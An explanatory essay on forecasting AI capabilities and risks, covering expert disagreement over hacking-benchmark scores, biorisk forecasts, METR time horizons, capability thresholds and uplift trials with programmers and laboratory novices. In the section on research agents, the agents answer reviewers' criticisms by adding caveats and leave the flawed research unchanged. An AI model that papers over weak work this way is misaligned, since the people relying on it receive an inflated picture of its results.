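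In 2022, a mathematician commenting on Steinhardt's results said he knew of an assistant professor who couldn't have won gold at the Olympiad, but he would be extremely surprised if AI replaced that professor before winning gold itself. He expected AI to win the medal before it could do the professor's job, but made no claim about how long before.

Accuracy on short-term questions has so far not shown whose long-term forecasts are most reliable. In the 2022 tournament, it had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk. Forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can also disagree about the next decade. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median date for artificial general intelligence was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. A major reason is that they disagree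 about how much a high benchmark score means.

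## Asking experts what score would be enough

Experts can interpret the same benchmark score very differently, as they did in the Cybench study by Murray and colleagues. They estimated a criminal group's chance of creating malware if a given exercise was the hardest its language model could solve. The baseline without the model was 25%.

The organisers invited 20 people who worked on both cybersecurity and AI, and nine came to a two-hour online workshop. Two had to leave after the first hour, and the organisers discarded the answers of two others who had misunderstood the question. That left five people's estimates for the three hardest exercises.

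The experts worked in two separate groups, small enough for everyone to speak. For each exercise they spent seven and a half minutes reading a description and writing down an estimate, five minutes discussing it within their group, and two and a half minutes revising it. These are the averages of the revised estimates:

| Fastest human team's time on the exercise | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
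| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

For the hardest exercise, the three people left in group A answered 70% or 75% and the two in group B both answered 38%, so nobody was near the average of 58%. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model able to solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought of the exercises as isolated puzzles, whereas someone developing real malware has to handle many connected problems at once. They also doubted that many criminals would know how to use a model well. Since the groups disagreed about what the exercises measure, a more precise score would not have resolved their disagreement.

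The conversations may have caused some of the gap. The two groups' averages were almost equal after the first exercise, but in the initial estimates for the second, made before discussing it, group A already averaged 43% and group B 27%. One member of group B noted on the last exercise that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about whether a task was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network. The organisers had put people from the same organisation in different groups, but with so few experts, most of the sceptics could have ended up together by chance.

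Suppose a government wanted to act as soon as a model doubled the criminals' chance of success from 25% to 50%. If we draw a straight line between group A's answers, a model would reach that threshold when it could solve an exercise that takes the fastest team a little over three hours. Group B's answers never reach 50%, so by their estimates no exercise in the study is hard enough to show that a model has reached it.

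The wording also allowed different assumptions. Experts asked how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once. Some felt that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimate each time. One member of group A gave a lower figure for the third exercise than for the second, reasoning that an exercise can take a long time merely because it is tedious.

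When the study came out, leading models could reliably solve most exercises that had taken the fastest team up to about half an hour, so the harder exercises represented the abilities of models that did not yet exist. By the end of 2025, the best score on the whole benchmark was 82%. It is still unclear which group was right, because nobody has a record of how often criminal groups now try and fail.

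### From one stage to a whole attack

Creating malware is only one stage of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method for turning such answers into an estimate of yearly damage. Analysts choose a scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack, and break it down into factors. They estimate each factor for a world without AI, using past incidents where they can. Next they pick a benchmark for each factor and ask experts how the factor would change if an AI system could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, they combine the answers. A task counts as solved if the system succeeds at it more than nine times in ten, which removes one of the pilot's ambiguities.

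The factors combine by multiplication:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the estimated chances of success at each stage, given that the previous stage succeeded.

As an invented example, suppose 20 groups each attempt ten attacks a year. Each attempt must succeed at four stages, with a 50% chance at each, and a successful attack causes $1 million in damage. About 6% of attempts succeed, and the expected damage is $12.5 million a year. Now suppose experts say that an AI system with a certain score would raise the chance at each stage to 60%, the number of groups to 25 and the attempts per group to 12. About 13% of attempts would then succeed, and the expected damage would roughly triple to $39 million a year, even though none of the three inputs rose by more than 25%.

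Errors multiply in the same way. An expert who is 10% too high on all seven factors will estimate almost twice the correct damage. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, but someone who overrates AI at one stage will probably overrate it at the others. Splitting the attack into more stages makes each one easier to think about, but it leaves out routes that nobody listed.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The work was so laborious that the nine specialists covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. It had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each person had up to 50 estimates to make per round, over two rounds, with a range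 and a reason for every estimate.

For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds. They could compare its estimates with human ones only for the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Across the whole chain, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. An earlier test had found that the model's estimates resembled those of the more cautious group in the pilot. Eight of the nine results therefore depend on simulated estimates that fall on one side of an unresolved disagreement.

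In two scenarios, AI with the abilities of late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those estimated for a world without AI. Removing a long tail of high values lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. Human experts made mistakes too. One apparently ignored the estimate for a world without AI and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same estimate at every level of difficulty.

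To combine the answers, the researchers ran a simulation many times, taking all the factors in each run from the same expert, which amounts to averaging the experts' distributions. For the human panel, the mean increase in risk was higher than three-quarters of the simulated values, so a minority of very high estimates raised it a lot. A median would have given a much lower figure from the same answers.

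The researchers also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice errors in the starting figures, which are the estimates for a world without AI. They altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. That is reassuring about these estimates, which concern attacks that have already happened, but nobody has tested the estimates for future AI systems this way. Even the starting figures are uncertain, because attackers reveal little and mostly talk about their successes.

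Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. The human panel's estimates varied much more for quantities than for probabilities, and the variation in quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Better data on how many groups attack small firms, and how often, might therefore narrow the forecast more than another set of hacking exercises.

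### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, put a similar question to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Participants then revised their estimate for each of 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, assuming that tests in early 2026 had shown the capability existed.

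One of the 13 was matching the best of five teams of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% in general and at 1.5% if AI had reached that level. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to match the team until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

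An expert who gave both median answers, a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk if AI matched the virologists by early 2026, must have thought AI was unlikely to match them by then. The overall forecast is an average of the forecasts with and without the capability, weighted by how likely the capability is. A 20% chance of a 1.5% risk contributes 0.3% by itself, so the expert could have put the chance of AI matching the virologists by early 2026 at no more than 20%. This fits the late dates that most of the experts gave.

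Now that AI has met the condition, such an expert should raise the forecast to 1.5% unless something else has changed. The expert could instead decide that the test was easier or less relevant than it had seemed. Either response may be honest, but the second would mean the score was never really a requirement. An organiser could guard against this by asking in advance what would make the expert reinterpret the test.

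The conditional forecast also overstates how much the tested ability adds to the risk, because a result that came years early would be a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general. Someone who heard in early 2025 that AI would match the virologists within a year would also expect other abilities to be further along by 2028, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% includes the danger from those abilities too.

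Forecasters predicted a smaller increase in risk when the Forecasting Research Institute later asked about practical work. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they expected the risk of an outbreak to double if a repeat of a laboratory trial with novices found a fivefold uplift from language models. The studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, it is odd that a written test result would raise the risk fivefold when a large improvement in the laboratory would only double it.

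A capability's risk also depends on the precautions in place. In one scenario, AI had enabled half of non-experts to complete a demanding virology task, and the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies had safeguards against misuse and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders. A test score that would be too high without these measures might therefore be acceptable with them.

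Events will not soon show which of these estimates is right. A decade without such an epidemic would be 97% likely if the yearly risk were 0.3% and 86% likely if it were 1.5%, so it would favour the lower figure by a ratio of only about 1.1 to one. Only the forecast of when AI would match the virologists could be checked quickly, and most participants were wrong about that by five years or more.

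### A requirement of one year or three

METR's time horizon looks better suited to setting requirements, because it expresses ability as a length of human work. METR has skilled people carry out a set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

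Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI system works, so a system with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in a few minutes.

The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Suppose k is 0.86, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon. A system that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would then succeed 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, and 98% of the time only on tasks of six or seven minutes. The headline figure of ten hours would therefore greatly overstate what the system could do for a company that needed work to be right 98% of the time.

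The AI Futures Project uses the 80% horizon to mark the arrival of its Automated Coder. No such system exists, so the forecasters cannot measure its horizon and have to judge what value would be enough. To do this, they guess how long a company's engineering projects take and how much harder those projects are than METR's tasks of the same length. METR's tasks need clear instructions and a way to score the result, but an engineer's project may have neither. The greater the difference in difficulty, the longer the horizon an AI system would need on METR's tasks before a company could rely on it for real work.

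Kokotajlo currently requires one working year, down from three. If a working year is 2,000 hours, these requirements are 9.3 and 10.9 doublings above the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR measured for Mythos Preview. With a doubling every four months, reaching them would take 37 and 44 months from that measurement. Lowering the requirement from three years to one shortens the wait by a little over six months at that rate, but would shorten it by 11 months if each doubling took seven months, as the LEAP experts' forecast for 2026 implied.

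These are not the project's own dates, because its model allows successive doublings to get easier. When they do, the last doublings take less time than the earlier ones, so removing them from the requirement saves less than six months.

Other requirements differ by much more than a factor of three. The AI company researcher quoted earlier singled out a 50% horizon of 40 hours as a level to watch. With k at 0.86, that corresponds to an 80% horizon of eight hours, 1/250 of Kokotajlo's one year. The gap is eight doublings, or 32 months at the faster pace. The two may not disagree, since the researcher was not describing a fully automated coder, but substituting one figure for the other would be a large error.

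A required time horizon of one year is hard to check in advance. It is more than 600 times longer than the horizon METR measured, and to test it METR would have to find people willing to spend a year or more on each task.

### Thresholds without numbers

AI developers and governments also have to decide what level of ability is too high. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts in the autumn of 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements on the subject. The team included researchers from the University of Oxford and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They invited 379 people, and 166 took part, many of them from the OECD's own network of AI policy experts.

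The survey distinguished several kinds of threshold. A training-compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train a model. A capability threshold describes what the model can do and the precautions that would then be adequate. A risk threshold states a probability and severity of harm. Training compute is the easiest to measure and the easiest for outsiders to verify, but some respondents thought companies could get around a compute threshold and that it would soon be out of date. Most agreed that compute should not be the only basis for calling a system unacceptably risky.

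Respondents generally wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and that companies did not set alone. They agreed that any threshold should be justified, but not on what would justify a particular one. Respondents rated statements and did not estimate requirements themselves, so the survey can't show whether they would have chosen similar scores. Some respondents questioned whether thresholds were appropriate, but Schuett and colleagues did not explicitly ask about this, so the questions may have encouraged support for thresholds in general.

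The US aviation regulator sets a numerical risk threshold, requiring that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By contrast, Murray and colleagues explain, the safety frameworks of leading AI companies set thresholds for capability and attach precautions to each, without measuring the risk itself. If a company defines a threshold in words, such as giving significant help to a novice, no test score settles whether a model has crossed it, so the company's staff and advisers have to judge whether the results amount to significant help.

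People could disagree about that judgement just as the two groups in the malware pilot did. Group A would probably have called a model that solved the hardest exercise a significant help to criminals, and group B might not have. The company also has an interest in the answer. Respondents to the thresholds survey warned that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. A fixed threshold gives little protection if the people who interpret the tests can keep finding reasons to dismiss a high score.

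A numerical risk threshold would at least let a government decide how much risk to accept before experts estimated what score corresponded to it. For example, the median forecast in the biology study was a 1.5% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic if an AI system matched the virologists. Such a system would exceed a limit of 1% but not one of 2%. The forecast is too uncertain, though, for the choice between those limits to mean much in practice. Respondents to the thresholds survey also saw the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk as a problem.

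### How much can the scores support?

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones by relating ability to the computing power used in training, but concluded that the public data could not support this analysis. Only seven of the 62 AI systems in his sample had both a published estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon from METR. None of the 35 systems with publicly released weights had a METR horizon, and most of the other 27 had a horizon but no compute estimate.

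METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the sample, or 73%. If its tasks favour work that language models do well, forecasts based on these results will share that bias. Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he chose which systems to analyse. The share for the whole field could be much lower, and he doesn't claim otherwise. But the gap between the compute and horizon records is easy to check and doesn't depend much on which minor systems he left out.

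His most useful result for anyone setting a requirement is that each doubling on the original version of METR's tests corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on its successor, Time Horizon 1.1, on average across the seven systems with results on both. If the pattern continued that far, a requirement set ten doublings above some system on the old version would be about 12 doublings above it on the new one, which makes the requirement four times as long.

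The expert's date would stay the same if both the requirement and the growth rate came from the new version. But if the expert combined the old requirement with the new growth rate of four months per doubling, they would calculate a wait of 40 months instead of 48. The correction is very uncertain because it is based on only seven systems. Costa's 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39 new doublings for each old one, so the requirement might need to be anywhere from 1.2 to 15 times longer. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems with results on both versions.

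Costa recommends that forecasters state which version of a test they mean, and that organisations run the same systems on old and new versions. Experts who name a required score could likewise give the test version along with the number. Kokotajlo's requirement of one year would then have a fixed meaning, even if he was wrong about what such a system could do.

Researchers have tried to make scores easier to interpret by comparing them with human performance. Cybench uses the fastest team's time, METR uses the time a skilled person takes, and the virology test uses the score of a leading team. Each comparison depends on the people chosen. An exercise that took the fastest team in a hacking contest five hours might take an ordinary professional several days. Costa recommends that researchers state who the people were and give them the same tools and time as the AI system.

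Even if the people are well chosen, an AI system can match their scores without having their other abilities, as with the IQ test in the 1964 study. People who score highly on the virology test have usually spent years in laboratories and can handle samples and equipment, but an AI system can get the same score without that experience.

Murray and colleagues concluded from their pilot that building more hacking exercises would not resolve the disagreement between their two groups. They suggested uplift studies instead, which measure how much an AI system helps people with a realistic task and so leave experts less to guess. These studies are expensive, though, and each covers only the models that existed when it began.

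## Trials of practical ability

An uplift study can also test forecasters, if the researchers collect predictions before anyone knows the outcome.

### Experienced programmers

METR ran a trial of this kind between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known software projects. The developers listed real jobs that their projects needed, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each job. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

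The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. The researchers described the trial in detail to outside experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. On average, 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. But the tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

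These forecasts were clearly wrong. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so even its most favourable end is far from the forecast saving of 24%. The developers could tell which jobs would take longer, since their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they were wrong about how AI would affect those times.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Their projects averaged more than a million lines, with strict standards and unwritten conventions that only the developers knew. In early tests, METR found that AI working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation, tests or correct formatting. A benchmark that checks only whether the code runs correctly would count such work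 as a success, even though the project's maintainers would not accept it.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of the 21 possible explanations they examined, but had too little data to separate their effects. They also warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may help much more. But the forecasters knew which projects were in the trial, so they could have allowed for that difference.

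### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten developers from the original trial and 47 new ones. By then, many developers did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

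METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new developers (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the data unreliable and think the estimates probably understate the benefit, because the missing tasks are those on which developers expected AI to help most.

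A reanalysis gives some support to that view. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Including more of those tasks would therefore have raised the average by an unknown amount.

The original prediction of a 24% saving is well inside the interval for the returning developers. It was clearly wrong in the spring of 2025 but may have been right by the end of the year; the second trial was too imprecise to settle this.

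People's own estimates can't substitute for trial results. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during the first trial, which found a slowdown, and by 2 in March 2026. They predicted 2.5 for March 2027. The survey and the trial could both be right, because they involved different people and value is not the same as speed. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured speedups, gave lower estimates than any other group.

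METR has since tried a design in which all participants use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers a single task with a clear numerical goal. It also compares the two models only with each other, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

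### Novices in a laboratory

In the virology test from the previous section, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about their own specialities, but nobody knew whether it could help a beginner do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit research group, tested this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and the leading language models, including o3, and 76 others to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks with no instruction except safety training. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence representing the steps to make a virus from its genetic code. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

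Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. In an analysis they chose afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI may therefore have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their chances.

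The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people were measured at every step, but it suggests that AI helped them get further even when they didn't finish. A trial that records only completion would miss such progress until it was enough for more people to finish.

Several things kept participants from turning the models' knowledge into finished results. In the DNA assembly task, people with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order correctly, because the models often recommended the wrong materials. Expert virologists might have noticed the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows how to handle samples better than text does. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. However,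 those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so encouraging people to use them more might not have helped.

### Had anyone predicted the result?

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the outcome. The table compares their median forecasts for the core sequence with the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial. The last column is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

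| Source | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasts for the AI group were too high. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would have been about 0.4%. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group is harder to reject, because at that rate five or fewer successes would occur about 9% of the time.

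It is much less certain that the forecasters also overestimated the uplift. For the core sequence, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio in the table. Even if AI had tripled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the effect about one time in four. The trial therefore refutes the forecast that about a quarter of novices with AI would succeed, but not the forecast that AI would double their chances.

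A few able people could also have determined the result of the comparison. In the internet group, 55% succeeded at growing cells, 18% at assembling DNA and 12% at producing the virus. If success at each task were independent, only about one of the group's 76 members would have completed all three, but five did. The same people evidently tended to succeed at all the tasks, and chance might have put one or two more of them in either group.

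The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, although they know the work best. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Yet the ratio of their two medians, 1.3, implies the smallest proportional benefit from AI and is close to the later estimate of 1.42 for a typical task. With only 17 virologists, this could be luck. The superforecasters came closest to the actual rates, although they had been less accurate than specialists about AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. Caution about new technology makes forecasts more accurate when little happens, so it is hard to tell from one trial whether the superforecasters understood this case better.

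Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial justified a small reduction at most, because it could not rule out a substantial uplift.

### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Trials, by contrast, follow a small number of people closely. The study compared developers who had begun using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but produced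 only 30% more releases (versions that users can install).

A forecaster who assumed that releases would rise in line with commits would therefore have overestimated the gain sixfold. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage in which both inputs matter equally, this gives:

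output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1. Doubling the amount of code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and any further increase in code can add only a tiny fraction of a percentage point. To get more finished software, people would have to review faster or let AI take over the review.

Some of the difference may come from how developers count their work. AI can write longer code for the same purpose, or split a change into more commits. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour of work they had forecast, although they took longer to finish. The 180% figure may therefore overstate how much more work developers did, which would make the bottleneck look more severe than it is.

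Demand may be another limit. In a study of four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study was not a randomised trial, and it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where AI's effect could be larger or smaller.

### Research that its judges rejected

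In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project alone. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The researchers chose this method over anonymous peer review because reviewers are inconsistent. When a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

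The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak tests. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent. The agents lacked the judgement to see that the work was not good enough and to start again.

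The 12 coauthors who made predictions gave a median chance of 30% for at least a weak acceptance. If each paper independently had that chance, both would be rejected about half the time, so the result is almost no evidence on whether 30% was too high. Their predictions about engineering were easier to judge. Nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, which was too pessimistic.

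The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. But two questions are too few to show how often AI would fail at research. Companies may also be able to speed up AI development without agents that can complete a project alone.

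### Results that age quickly

Four new leading models came out during the biology trial, according to a post by one of its organisers (METR, 2026). GPT-5 reached the participants only about two weeks before it ended. The results appeared six months after the trial finished. At the recent pace, models' time horizons nearly triple in six months, although their laboratory skills may not improve as fast.

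The organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million and was too small to give a precise answer. A trial would need around 300 people in each group, about four times as many as the first had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a success rate of 6.6%. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are close to the last measurement, and they could be far too low if a new model removes whatever stopped most people from finishing.

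According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered this share very uncertain.

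Staff gave far higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate for some tasks, the overall gain could be much smaller. If AI made half of a project's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the project would finish only 1.8 times as fast.

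This is consistent with the failure of the research agents, because Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant and still supply the judgement that the agents lacked. The measure of progress also relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work. Outsiders can't examine the case fully, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily.

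This time, at least some specialists seem to have underestimated the speed-up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above Greenblatt's range, but the lower end of METR's range is 1.3, so his forecast was probably, though not certainly, too low.
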